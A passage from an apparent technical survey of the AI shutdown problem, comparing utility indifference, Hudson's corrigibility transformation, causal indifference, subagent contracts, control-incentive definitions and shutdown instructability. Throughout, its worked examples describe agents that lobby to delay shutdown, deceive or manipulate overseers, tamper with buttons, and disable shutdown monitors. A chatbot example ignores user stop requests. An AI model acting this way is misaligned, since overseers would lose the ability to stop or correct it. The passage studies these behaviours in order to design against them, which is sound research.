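A shutdown button has no fixed time t. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, carries the correction over to an agent that acts over many steps, adds up a reward for each step, and may face a press at any of them. Before the press the agent receives R_N, the step-by-step counterpart of U_N. In the step that begins just after the press it receives R_S + f_c, and from then on R_S alone. The balancing term is

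f_c(x) = V(R_N, x) − V(R_S, x)

where V(R, x) is the total that an R-maximiser would collect from the state of the world x, counting later rewards for less. This is the per-observation bonus again, with the whole state of the world at the press in place of a1 and o.

Holtman simulated it with an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps and can predict everything that happens. It can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars in each step. An electric car is always worth 1, while a petrol car is worth 2 before people press a button to stop petrol production and −2 afterwards. If the agent doesn't influence them, they press it at the end of the sixth step. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

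Without a correction, the agent lobbied for delay. When one lobbying step could delay the press by five steps, it lobbied in every fifth step, so the press never came. Holtman could remove the incentive by manually raising the value of an electric car after the press to exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press, just as the plain switch fails when the value of shutdown is set too low or too high. With the correction f_c, the agent never lobbied, whether one lobbying step could move the press by 0.2 steps or by 5. It built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars from then on.

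Holtman's agent, like Armstrong's, made long-term investments as though nobody would stop it. In one simulation the agent could give up a step's output to install a line that would make 20 petrol cars per step. It did so even in the sixth step, just before the button press made the new line useless. Holtman nevertheless warns against saying that the agent believes the button will never be pressed. Its calculations include an exact prediction of the press, and this affects its behaviour in some unusual cases.

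The simulations also show why it matters that f_c starts from the present state. Holtman first rewrote f(a1) for many steps, in a form that depended on what the agent would expect from its previous action if no press followed. For an agent that is certain of a press, this leads to the same division by zero that Armstrong faced when X was predictable. The simulator filled the gap with zero, and the agent lobbied for delay. Holtman then dropped both conditions about the button and compared R_N with R_S after the same previous action. This agent behaved well when its lobbying power was weak, but pushed for an earlier press when it was strong. The comparison replayed the last step before the press. If the agent had lobbied in that step, it had built nine petrol cars, worth 18 under R_N and −18 under R_S, and the correction added the difference of 36 to its reward. Since later rewards count for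 less, an earlier press made this bonus worth more. The term f_c involves no previous step and no condition about the button, so neither problem arises.

Holtman proves that the agent takes the same actions as a pure R_N-maximiser before the press and the same actions as a pure R_S-maximiser from the press onwards. The proof works backwards. In the step after the press, f_c does not affect the agent's choice, just as f(a1) did not. The total value at that step is V(R_S, x) + V(R_N, x) − V(R_S, x) = V(R_N, x). Any earlier calculation that includes a press can therefore use the value of continuing under R_N instead, which makes the whole calculation the same as an R_N-maximiser's.

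The proof needs three conditions. The agent must always have, and choose, a best action that leaves its reward function unchanged. Each reward function must score events the same way regardless of which one the agent holds. The rest of the world must also react to the agent the same way regardless of which one it holds, since otherwise the two R_S terms may not cancel.

The condition that the agent keeps its reward function intact can fail if something in the world gives the agent an incentive to change it. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars if it deleted f_c. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied against the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, it took 5,006 cars to persuade the agent. Holtman cautions that too high a penalty would make the agent devote a lot of resources to guarding against remote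 dangers and leave it open to blackmail by anyone who threatened to alter its reward function.

As with f(a1), the agent may still touch the button when doing so increases its utility under the normal goal. The simulated agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it reduced a step's output by 1%, and tampered with it when that raised output by 1%. Holtman proposes making tampering harder. For example, a remote centre could keep sending the agent signed permission to continue, and a missing signal would count as a button press, so the agent would have to steal or break the signing key to disable the button. This is an engineering measure, and its strength depends on how hard the key is to get. Holtman adds that an agent that satisfies all the desiderata may still lobby for other reasons.

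### Letting the agent refuse

Bob and the factory agent receive credit for ignoring a press, although they obey it. In Hudson's corrigibility transformation, the agent really can ignore it. The transformation applies to an agent with a goal G, which consists of a reward function and a discount factor for later rewards. An update is any change to this goal, including a shutdown, that people send through a designated channel. The steps are:

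1. Give every action two versions, one that refuses any update arriving during the action and one that accepts it. Refusing costs nothing.
2. For each action a in each state s, predict Q(s, a, refuse), the total the agent can expect under G if it takes a, refuses updates, and goes on pursuing G.
3. Reward the refusing version of the action with Q(s, a, refuse), and the accepting version with the same amount plus a small bonus δ.
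4. Set the discount factor to zero, so that the agent cares only about the reward for its present choice.
5. Pay the reward when the agent chooses the action, before it carries the action out.

Because the agent can refuse updates freely in the first step, it never gains under G by giving up value to block one. In the opening example, if the agent refuses all shutdown requests, the honest action is worth 10 and the action that prevents a press is worth 9. The transformed goal keeps these scores for the refusing versions and, if δ is 1, gives the accepting versions 11 and 10. The agent therefore takes the honest action and accepts a shutdown, whatever the chance of a press. The bonus is the same for every accepting action and does not depend on whether an update arrives, so it gives the agent no reason to cause one. The risky plan scores 8 plus the bonus, because an agent that refuses to stop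 carries out the plan whether it is sound or faulty.

Because the agent receives its compensation early, its score cannot depend on whether it survives to pursue its goal. It also gains nothing by rewriting the goal or the process that scores it, since the change would come too late to affect the compensation. Unlike f_c, the method does not need a utility function for shutdown. If an update would also make the agent more capable, so that accepting might score higher under G, Hudson replaces the value of refusing with the larger of the values of refusing and accepting. The transformation does not rule out blocking updates when doing so loses the agent no utility, so Hudson recommends designing the update channel so that disrupting it loses the agent at least a little.

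Hudson's main result, Theorem 3.1, concerns "basic" goals, whose rewards do not depend on which goal the agent holds, so the agent has no reason to value keeping its goal for its own sake. The theorem states that the transformed version of any basic goal is corrigible, which for Hudson means roughly that guaranteeing the goal's survival through updates would never change which actions are best. If each action also affects the rest of the world in the same way whatever goal the agent holds, then a best policy under the transformed goal takes the same actions as a best policy under the original goal G, always in the version that accepts updates, and has the same expected reward under G until the first update request.

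With a discount factor of zero, the best actions are those with the highest immediate reward. That reward is the value of refusing, plus the same bonus for every accepting action. A refused update can't change the agent's goal, so guaranteeing the goal's survival doesn't change any of the rewards. The ranking of the underlying actions is also the same as under G.

Performance is equal only before a request, and only if people treat the agent the same way whatever its goal. Hudson expects any difference in treatment to help corrigible agents, because people would cooperate with them more readily. Hudson also shows that, if goals were guaranteed to survive updates, no other goal would do better by the standard of G, and concludes that no corrigible goal can outperform the transformed one.

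A learning system has to get its predictions from training. Hudson describes replacing rewards for achieving a goal with rewards for how well each action would have served that goal if the agent had refused updates. A second output of the same neural network can learn to predict this. When no update arrives, refusing and accepting lead to the same results, so the network can learn about refusal from actions that accept. To learn the results of refusing an update that does arrive, the agent must sometimes refuse one. The method therefore gives the agent a working way to override its overseers and relies on the bonus to stop the agent from using it.

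Hudson tested this in gridworlds. In the first, an agent earns 32 for reaching a goal square, but it must first cross two tiles, each of which shuts it down with 90% probability. One tile represents the designated channel, and the agent can refuse its request. The agent can't refuse the other tile. Each tile has a button that disables it. The intended behaviour is to disable only the undesignated tile and to accept a shutdown from the designated one. Hudson trained 64 agents with each method. When both tiles were active, the agents behaved as follows.

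| Training | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the designated tile | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89.1% | 0% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| Standard | 6.3% | 78.1% | 10.9% | 87.5% |
| Reward of 128 for accepting shutdown | 9.4% | 75.0% | 10.9% | 85.9% |
| Refusal made impossible | 0% | 0% | 62.5% | 48.4% |

The transformed agents accepted about as many shutdowns as the tile could send. The agents that could not refuse mostly went out of their way to disable the designated tile, as the theory predicts. The transformed agents always reached the goal when the designated tile was already off.

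The result for the large reward is harder to interpret. An agent that gets 128 for shutting down and 32 for reaching the goal should accept nearly every request, and should even keep stepping back onto the tile until a request comes. Hudson's agents mostly refused, and none of them returned to the tile. All the agents first practised actions that refuse shutdown and then learned for only 1,024 more episodes, so those with the large reward had probably not yet learned to pursue it. The experiment shows that agents can learn the transformed goal quickly in a small world, but it is weaker evidence about how the rival rewards would perform after longer training.

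In the second gridworld, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit for a reward of 1 each. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Standard agents accepted an update in about 5% of runs. With fruit on 60% of the squares, transformed agents accepted one in 97.7% of runs and agents with a large reward for updating in 96.4%. With fruit on 20% of the squares, transformed agents accepted one in 95.0% of runs and large-reward agents in 74.4%. Hudson attributes the lower figure to the large reward coming too rarely for the agents to learn from it properly. Agents that could not refuse updates largely avoided supervised fruit, picking 0.33 per run on the 60% grid, where standard agents picked 7.82. They also gathered less ripe fruit, 5.44 compared with 8.09.

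Hudson also put a version of the transformed goal into the prompts of three language models. In coding tasks, this reduced the average rate at which the models disabled a monitor that could shut them down from 73% to 1%. The result shows that the models can follow such an instruction, but not that training would give them the goal.

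## Intervening on the button: causal indifference and control incentives

An agent with the per-observation bonus still prevented a press that would have sent the building crew home. Intervening on the button can remove the motive for that too. The agent calculates as though something outside the world will set the button and nothing it does can make a press more or less likely.

An agent gains by influencing the button only if its influence changes the chance of a press and the press changes its utility. Utility indifference removes the second condition by adjusting the utilities. Intervening removes the first by deleting every arrow into the button, including those that run from the agent's action through the overseer's knowledge, mood or health. Deceiving the overseer, hiding the button and pressing it all work through such arrows, so the agent no longer gains from any of them. Designers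 don't have to list these strategies or calculate the right compensation for a shutdown.

### Two cases, each set from outside

Carey and Everitt write causal indifference in its simplest form. The agent looks for the policy, meaning a first action and a plan for what to do after each observation, that maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

The chance of a press does not appear in this sum. The plan can still depend on the button, so the agent pursues U_N if it observes no press and shuts down if it observes one. In the opening example, with shutdown worth 2, the honest action scores 10 + 2 = 12 and each manipulative action scores 11. The scores stay the same if a press sends the building crew home, because do(no press) keeps the crew at work after every action. That holds only if the crew reacts to the press itself. If the crew leaves because the overseer has lost confidence,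 setting the button does not bring the crew back, and the agent gains by keeping the overseer confident.

The formula resembles Arbital's fixed-weight rule but uses do() instead of conditioning. Because of this change, a faulty plan is as likely in the pressed case as in the unpressed one, so the agent can raise a case's expected utility only by improving what happens in that case. It therefore prefers the dull plan to the risky one if both allow an equally good shutdown.

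The two terms have equal weight, but designers can change the balance by rescaling U_S. Suppose an agent can either build a factory, which is worth 10 if the agent keeps running and 0 if it has to shut down, or hold its budget in reserve, which is worth 8 if it keeps running and 6 if it has to shut down. Holding the budget scores 14 and the factory scores 10. If the designers divide U_S by four, the factory still scores 10, but holding the budget scores only 9.5. Because the pressed case always has some weight, the agent has a reason to prepare for a shutdown.

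The intervention doesn't have to be imaginary. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, connects the button to a three-sided die. With a tiny probability ε the die shows a, and a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down however hard anyone pushes. With the same probability it shows b, and the mechanism pushes the button down by itself. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent sees the button but not the die, and receives q × U_N if the die shows a, (1 − q) × U_S if it shows b, and nothing in all other cases. Its expected utility is then

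ε × (q × E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(press)])

The agent has no reason to touch the button, since physical force doesn't affect the button in the only cases where the agent can gain. After a press, the agent can still gain only if the die showed b, so it maximises U_S. If q is one half, Taylor expects the agent to gather resources before the time when the button might be pressed and to postpone important decisions until afterwards. If q is very close to 1, the agent behaves like a variant of the utility-indifferent agent. The die is the same kind of device as the rare staff check on the concert robot. Taylor nevertheless concludes that the rule fails, partly because the agent would accept bad bets on the button's state.

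A similar weighting fits into an ordinary utility function. Another reader of the paper by Soares and colleagues generalised the per-observation bonus with a fixed constant p:

U(a1, o, a2) = (1 − p) × U_N(a1, o, a2) + p × max_b U_S(a1, o, b) if o is not in Press

U(a1, o, a2) = p × U_S(a1, o, a2) + (1 − p) × max_b U_N(a1, o, b) if o is in Press

Every observation is now worth (1 − p) times the best the agent could get under U_N plus p times the best it could get under U_S, whether or not it belongs to Press. As p approaches zero, the agent behaves like the one with the per-observation bonus. It also has the same problem with the building crew.

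Nate Soares suggested intervening inside the utility function. After no press, the agent receives U_N plus E[U_S | do(press)], and after a press it receives U_S plus E[U_N | do(no press)]. This is only partly causal, because the agent still receives the actual U_N when the overseer approves of the plan. The risky plan scores 9.73 in 74% of cases and 8 in the other 26%, averaging about 9.28, plus the same shutdown term as the dull plan, so the agent prefers the risky plan. An agent with Carey and Everitt's objective does not, because that objective intervenes in both terms.

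### Letting the agent's own policy set the odds

The designers choose all these weights, whereas Olah and Taylor's rule uses the real probability of a press. The full version of their rule also replaces conditioning with do(). Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) states the goal in general terms, as maximising a quantity while ignoring any effect that passes through some variable B. For example, an agent could maximise its reward signal while ignoring the effect of its actions on the program that computes the reward. It would then gain nothing by rewriting the program.

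The rule compares probability distributions over actions, because the agent may choose at random. To score an alternative d' against the agent's actual distribution d:

1. Draw an action from d and find out whether a press follows it.
2. Draw a separate action from d'.
3. Set the button by intervention to the state found in step 1, and work out the utility of the action from step 2.
4. Average over all the draws.

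The distribution d is a solution if no alternative scores higher against d than d itself does. The agent's policy determines the probability that the button is pressed, but the agent treats that probability as beyond its control.

Taylor illustrates the rule with a game that has four actions. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes if the button is not pressed, and a measure of how well it shut down if the button is pressed.

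| Action | Resulting state of the button | Utility with the button set to "not pressed" | Utility with the button set to "pressed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Not pressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed, by the overseer | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Not pressed | 9 | 0 |

An agent with the plain switch would destroy the button, which yields 9. Pressing it yields 5, and the other two actions yield nothing. Under Olah and Taylor's rule, no single action is a solution. If the agent shuts down at once, the button is not pressed, and with the button set to "not pressed" the agent would do better to make 10 paperclips. If the agent makes 10 paperclips, the overseer presses the button, and with the button set to "pressed" the agent would do better to shut down at once. Pressing the button is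 worse than shutting down at once in the pressed case and no better in the unpressed case. Destroying the button is worse than making 10 paperclips in the unpressed case and no better in the pressed case.

The solution is for the agent to shut down at once half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. The chance of a press is then 0.5, and both actions score 0.5 × 10 = 5, against 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it. So the agent never gives up a paperclip to interfere with the button. But its real utility is always 0, because the overseer presses only when the agent has made paperclips. An agent using causal indifference with equal weights scores both actions at 10. With slightly more weight on no press, it makes the paperclips every time.

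A solution always exists if the agent may randomise, which follows from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Suppose a set is closed, bounded and convex, meaning that it contains the line between any two of its points. Suppose also that each point is assigned a non-empty, closed, convex subset, and that the assignments have a closed graph, which means roughly that they fit together in the limit. The theorem guarantees that some point lies in its own assigned subset. Here the points are the agent's distributions over actions, and each distribution's subset contains the distributions that score highest against it. A mixture of two distributions is another distribution, and a mixture of two best alternatives is also best, so the conditions hold. They fail if the agent must choose a single action, because no action lies between making paperclips and shutting down.

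Game theorists use the same theorem to prove that games have Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Taylor notes that a program for finding equilibria can find these solutions too. The solutions also share a weakness with some Nash equilibria. When the odds of a press are even, any mixture of the two best actions scores 5, so the agent has no reason to prefer the half-and-half mixture that keeps the odds even.

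Taylor then tried a game of ten steps. At each step the agent can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press the button or destroy it, and the overseer presses the button once the agent has made eight paperclips. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips if the button is never pressed, and the number of steps it spends shut down if it is. Taylor proposed making seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, which scores 5 when the chance of a press is 0.5. But at those odds the agent can score 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 by making eight paperclips, looking at the button, and making two more if it hasn't been pressed. A mixture that passes the test gives probability 5/9 to making paperclips until the button is pressed and 4/9 to shutting down at once. Both options then score 50/9, or about 5.6. The agent either does nothing or works until the overseer stops it, so using the real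 odds of a press does not give the overseer a more useful agent.

### Two subagents and a contract

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, replace the weighted sum with a negotiation between two subagents within one agent. One maximises E[U_N | do(no press)] and the other E[U_S | do(press)], each given the agent's observations so far. Both must agree on every action, and if either vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action chosen in advance. The subagents can also make binding contracts with each other.

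Wentworth and Lorell expect the subagents to bet all their influence on the button. The U_N subagent plans as though the button will certainly not be pressed, so by its own estimate it loses nothing by promising the U_S subagent full control after a press. Likewise, the U_S subagent promises the U_N subagent full control if there is no press. Once the button's state is known, one of them controls the agent completely, which gives the behaviour the designers want.

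Before that, the veto protects both goals. Suppose the default action is worth 1 to each subagent, plan A is worth 5 to the U_N subagent and 0 to the U_S subagent, and plan B is worth 4 and 2. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the weighted sum is higher for plan A (3.75) than for plan B (3.5). But the U_S subagent vetoes plan A, and the two can agree on plan B. How far the agent leans towards either goal depends on the subagents' relative bargaining power, which takes the place of Taylor's q. Wentworth says this power mostly determines the probability of a press that the combined agent appears to use.

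Wentworth and Lorell also claim that the agent won't manipulate the button, because each subagent plans as though nothing in the world affects the button. This is the claim they are least confident about. One reader tried to refute it with an example in which three cases are equally likely: the overseer presses the button, the overseer doesn't press it, or the agent gains control of it. The first two cases are worth 0 to both subagents, and the third is worth 6 to the U_N subagent and −6 to the U_S subagent. The subagents must decide whether the agent should press the button if it gains control.

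| Subagent and method | Average if the agent would press | Average if it would not |
|---|---|---|
| U_N subagent, conditioning on no press | 0 | 3 |
| U_S subagent, conditioning on a press | −3 | 0 |
| U_N subagent, do(no press) | 2 | 2 |
| U_S subagent, do(press) | −2 | −2 |

If the subagents condition on the button, both gain by agreeing not to press it, because that moves the case where they have control from the pressed group to the unpressed one. If they use do() instead, each averages over all three cases whatever they decide, so neither gains from the agreement. The reader had assumed conditioning and accepted the point.

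Other objections concern the negotiation between the subagents. The obvious default is to do nothing, but the U_S subagent may prefer that to every alternative and veto them all. It might also veto an investment that brings a small loss now and a gain later, because it is sure that shutdown will come first. Wentworth replies that U_S need not count such losses, which is true but adds a requirement to a function that nobody knows how to write. A subagent could also threaten to veto everything unless it gets an equal share, so designers may not be able to give one subagent more bargaining power than the other.

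The proposal extends to many steps by giving the agent one subagent for each time at which the first press could come, and one for no press. Each subagent has a veto, and critics point out that a system with enough vetoes will almost always end up with the default. A defender replied that subagents for neighbouring times would have nearly the same preferences. That is plausible for a single button, but less so for an interface through which an overseer could request thousands of unrelated tasks.

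### A definition of the incentive

These arguments all depend on what the agent would gain through the button. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines that gain precisely, using a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with special nodes for the agent's decision and its utility. All the randomness comes from hidden noise variables, so the noise and the agent's policy together determine everything else. This lets us change a decision's effect on one variable without changing its other effects.

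Let X be a variable, d a decision the agent could make, and U its utility. The quantity U_{X_d} is a nested counterfactual, which one calculates in two stages. First find the value X would have if the agent made decision d. Then return to the agent's actual decision, set X to that value, and see what the utility is. The decision d therefore affects the utility only through X. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent observes,

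E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

for some decision d. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), explains the inequality as meaning, to a first approximation, that the agent could benefit from controlling X or would lose utility if it lost that control.

The diagram for the plain switch in the opening section needs only three nodes. The agent's action has arrows to the button and to utility, and the button has an arrow to utility. Setting the button "as if" the agent had taken another action means using the probability of a press after that other action, while still calculating utility from the action the agent actually takes.

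| Shutdown pays | Best action | Its expected utility | Utility with the button as if after another action | Control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Prevents the press | 8.3 | 5.5 (honest) | Yes |
| 9.5 | Honest | 9.75 | 9.95 (prevents the press) | Yes |
| 10 | Honest | 10 | 10 (any action) | No |

When shutdown yields 2, the agent would lose 2.8 without its control over the button. When shutdown yields 9.5, the agent acts honestly but would gain 0.2 if it could lower the chance of a press without any loss elsewhere. It leaves the button alone only because interfering would lose it more than it gained, and it would interfere if that loss were small enough. The definition therefore identifies a danger that observing the agent would not reveal.

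*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes such an incentive from an intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy. The honest agent in the middle row has an incentive to control the button, but it did not choose the honest action in order to affect the button.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent decides. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X does not affect the utility. Either way, U_{X_d} equals U for any choice of numbers. Conversely, for any diagram with the full path, some choice of numbers creates the incentive. The last row of the table has the path but no incentive, only because shutdown yields exactly 10. Causal indifference removes the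 path, so the designers do not need to find that number.

The theorem covers a single decision, but a shutdown problem has two. The usual solution is to fix the agent's later behaviour and treat the first action as the only decision. The later action can be analysed using response incentives. There is a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy reacts to changes in it, and Everitt and colleagues note that an incentive to respond to a shutdown button may be desirable. A good design therefore has a response incentive on the button for the agent's later action and no control incentive on it for the first.

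Carey and Everitt draw a diagram in which both causal and utility indifference pass the test. It shows the calculation that the agent optimises, where the first action no longer affects the request H. In the real world, the agent's actions can still change whether the overseer presses. Causal indifference gives some weight to both values of H, while utility indifference uses only H = 1, meaning no press. The diagram simplifies utility indifference, because Soares and colleagues' agent conditions on no press instead of setting the button. It shows that a utility-indifferent agent gains nothing from merely changing the chance of a press, but it leaves out the evidence that a press or its absence provides.

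### Leaving out one path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this removal of an arrow into a general method. It calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a user's political opinions. A path-specific objective scores an action by its effect on utility along every path that does not pass through the delicate part, Z. The agent calculates the utility of action a with Z set to the value it would have had after some default action. Since a cannot change that value, the agent has no control incentive on Z. Causal indifference is the special case in which Z is the shutdown request.

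In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. A penalty of 11 for pushing would reduce that to −1, but in realistic cases nobody would know how to specify the penalty.

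The agent with a path-specific objective calculates as though the person will stay where they are now. By that calculation pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way and gets a reward of 1. If the person has already fallen into the river, the agent takes the short way. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short way, for an average reward of 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty. Designers want an agent to treat a shutdown button the way this agent treats the person's position, responding to it without using it as a means.

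The result depends on the value chosen for Z. Designers can simulate what would happen under a trusted policy, use a rule for how Z normally develops, or freeze Z at its present value. The value must not depend on the action under evaluation, or the incentive returns. Farquhar and colleagues add that it should not depend on the agent's current policy either, because otherwise the usual guarantees that training settles on an optimal policy no longer apply. They treat Taylor's rule as a special case of their method, but Taylor's rule takes the probability of a button press from the agent's own policy. Olah and Taylor therefore need a fixed point, while an agent with fixed weights can simply maximise.

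These objectives can be difficult to estimate. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments cannot in general separate an action's effects through different paths, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. Taylor's die avoids this problem for a button that the overseer can press only once, because the mechanism actually sets the button in a few cases.

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that the agent is unlikely to do harm when it influences that part without a motive to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a simulated article recommender whose users become more interested in whatever they see. Training the recommender with path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

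An overseer's readiness to press the button may be unstable in the same way. Like a utility-indifferent agent, a causally indifferent one will take an action that is slightly better under U_N even if it also makes the overseer less watchful, and so less likely to press the button. The agent gains nothing from the overseer's inattention. Farquhar and colleagues say that a single example can show that a system is unstable, while proving stability remains an open problem.

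## Requiring good behaviour whatever the overseer wants or does

A causally indifferent agent gains nothing from an inattentive overseer, but its objective contains no check that the overseer can still stop it when necessary. Other definitions make that check directly by holding the agent's policy fixed and varying what the overseer wants, how the overseer behaves, or which corrections take effect.

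Suppose an agent has worked out exactly what its overseer wants and does it. Until the overseer changes their mind, the results look the same whether the overseer controls the agent or the agent merely happens to agree. After that, a controlled agent would yield and the other would carry on. This hypothetical matters in practice because designers cannot list the mistakes in U_N in advance. A guarantee that covers a large set of goals also covers the overseer's real goal, provided it is in the set, and nobody has to know which one it is.

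### Non-obstruction

In 2020 the alignment researcher Alex Turner turned this idea into a test that he called non-obstruction. An agent is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if, for every goal g in the set,

V(g, on) ≥ V(g, off)

V(g, on) is how well an overseer who pursues g can expect to do after activating the agent, and V(g, off) is how well the same overseer can expect to do without it. The overseer has a different policy for each goal, which is a plan for achieving it, but the agent has the same policy for every goal. The counterfactual is causal because the definition compares two branches that the overseer could choose, and neither choice counts as evidence about anything else.

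In Turner's example, an overseer who leaves the agent off can have either donuts or dogs. Once activated, the agent can produce donuts, dogs or pancakes. If it always makes pancakes, it obstructs every overseer who would rather have donuts or dogs. If it always makes donuts, it obstructs those who prefer dogs. An agent that hands the choice back to the overseer obstructs nobody, even if it knows nothing about people's tastes beforehand, because the overseer's decision reveals what they want.

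The inequality must hold for every goal in the set, so each added goal makes the test harder to pass. No agent passes if the set contains all goals, since one possible goal is that nobody ever activates an AI system. An agent that accepts correction from everyone except would-be torturers fails only if the set includes the torturers' goals, which most designers would leave out. The result also depends on the overseer's abilities. A very capable agent that cares only about paperclips would obstruct almost everyone today, but it might barely affect an overseer clever enough to work around it.

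An agent that causes a disaster can also pass if an unrelated, equally bad one was about to happen anyway, because the overseer ends up no worse off than in the baseline. One reader raised the case where people respond to the agent's absence by switching on a very similar agent, so the baseline includes what it was supposed to leave out. Turner answers that the baseline should be interpreted reasonably, as what the designers could achieve on their own in, say, a month.

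Neither non-obstruction nor corrigibility implies the other. An agent that hides, replaces the little energy it has used and later destroys itself obstructs nobody, though nobody can correct it. An agent that never resists correction can still obstruct people by acting too fast for them to correct it in time. Turner regards corrigibility as a useful means to non-obstruction because designers can rarely be sure beforehand that an agent will leave people able to achieve a wide range of goals.

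### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt bring this idea into the shutdown problem. As in the opening section, H = 0 is a press and S = 0 means that the agent and its subagents have stopped. U is the overseer's utility, on a scale where 0 is a neutral level. U_{S=0} is the utility the overseer would get if something stopped the agent at that point, after whatever it had already done. A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

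- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- **Vigilance:** whatever the overseer has observed, if E[U | observations] < E[U_{S=0} | observations], the overseer requests a shutdown. The policy must ensure this with probability 1.
- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

Obedience intervenes on the request, and caution intervenes on the shutdown itself. Vigilance uses both readings of "if", first conditioning on the overseer's observations and then comparing what the agent will actually do with an intervention that stops it. Conditioning is appropriate here because the overseer has to decide based on their own evidence.

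An overseer may ask for a shutdown more often than necessary and still count as vigilant, but better information reduces needless requests. Suppose one plan in five is faulty, and the overseer values a sound plan at 10, a faulty one at −50 and a shutdown at 0. If the agent reports faults honestly, a vigilant overseer stops only the faulty plans and gets 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. If the agent reports every plan as sound, the reports carry no information, and letting a plan proceed has an expected value of 8 − 10 = −2. A vigilant overseer must then stop every plan, so the deception gains the agent nothing.

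Carey and Everitt conclude that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withheld information, but the example only partly supports this. If a faulty plan loses 30 instead of 50, letting the deceptive agent proceed has an expected value of 8 − 6 = 2, so an overseer who never presses the button counts as vigilant. If the agent would obey a press, it is shutdown instructable, even though an honest report would have led the overseer to stop one plan in five. The definition therefore allows an agent to conceal faults as long as the rest of its work outweighs them.

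By Proposition 6, every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. The proof divides the situations in which the overseer might have to decide into two cases. Where shutdown would be better, vigilance ensures that the overseer requests it and obedience ensures that the agent stops, so the overseer gets the value of a shutdown. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as a shutdown. Averaging over all the situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and caution ensures that E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

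The conditions leave little room for error. If an overseer given honest reports overlooks one fault in ten, the average falls from 8 to 7 when a faulty plan loses 50, and to −2 when it loses 500.

Shutdown instructability covers the requirements for assistance with shutdown, working safety measures and obedient subagents in Soares and colleagues' informal definition, but only part of the ban on manipulation. Carey and Everitt note that an agent that was curing cancer could meet the definition while manipulating the overseer into giving it more computing power, since a vigilant overseer would still rather let it continue. It could even manipulate the overseer into being vigilant. Shutdown instructability depends on the agent's behaviour, whereas Soares and colleagues' definition depends partly on what the agent is trying to do. This makes shutdown instructability easier to test, because nobody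 has to look inside the agent or assume that it maximises a utility function. It also means that an agent is shutdown instructable only in relation to a particular overseer.

### A chatbot that serves its user without obeying

Vigilance requires constant supervision, which an agent that already knows the overseer's wishes might not need. Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown aligned* if the agent is certain to stop whenever the overseer's observations imply that stopping would be better. Vigilance has the same condition, except that the overseer must ask the agent to stop, rather than the agent having to stop. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, and a policy that is both cautious and shutdown aligned is beneficial, by nearly the same proof.

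Their running example is a chatbot that a company has trained to keep its user talking for as long as possible. The chatbot can steer the conversation to influence whether the user asks it to stop, and it can ignore a request, for instance by opening a new chat window. Suppose that a conversation is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 to the user, and that a shutdown is worth 0. Without manipulation, the user asks for a shutdown exactly when the conversation is bad for them. The chatbot's manipulation reverses this, so that the user instead asks for a shutdown exactly when the conversation is good for them.

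Under the respect-obey policy, the chatbot does not manipulate the user and does what the user asks. It talks only to users who value the conversation and scores 0.5 on average. Under the manipulate-invert policy, it manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. The two reversals cancel out, so it also talks only to users who value the conversation and scores 0.5. Both policies are shutdown aligned, but only respect-obey is obedient.

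The difference appears when the user changes.

| User | Respect-obey | Manipulate-invert | Shutdown in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gets 1 if obeyed and −1 if not | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Same values, but manipulation no longer works | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Never asks for a shutdown, and a bad conversation costs 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

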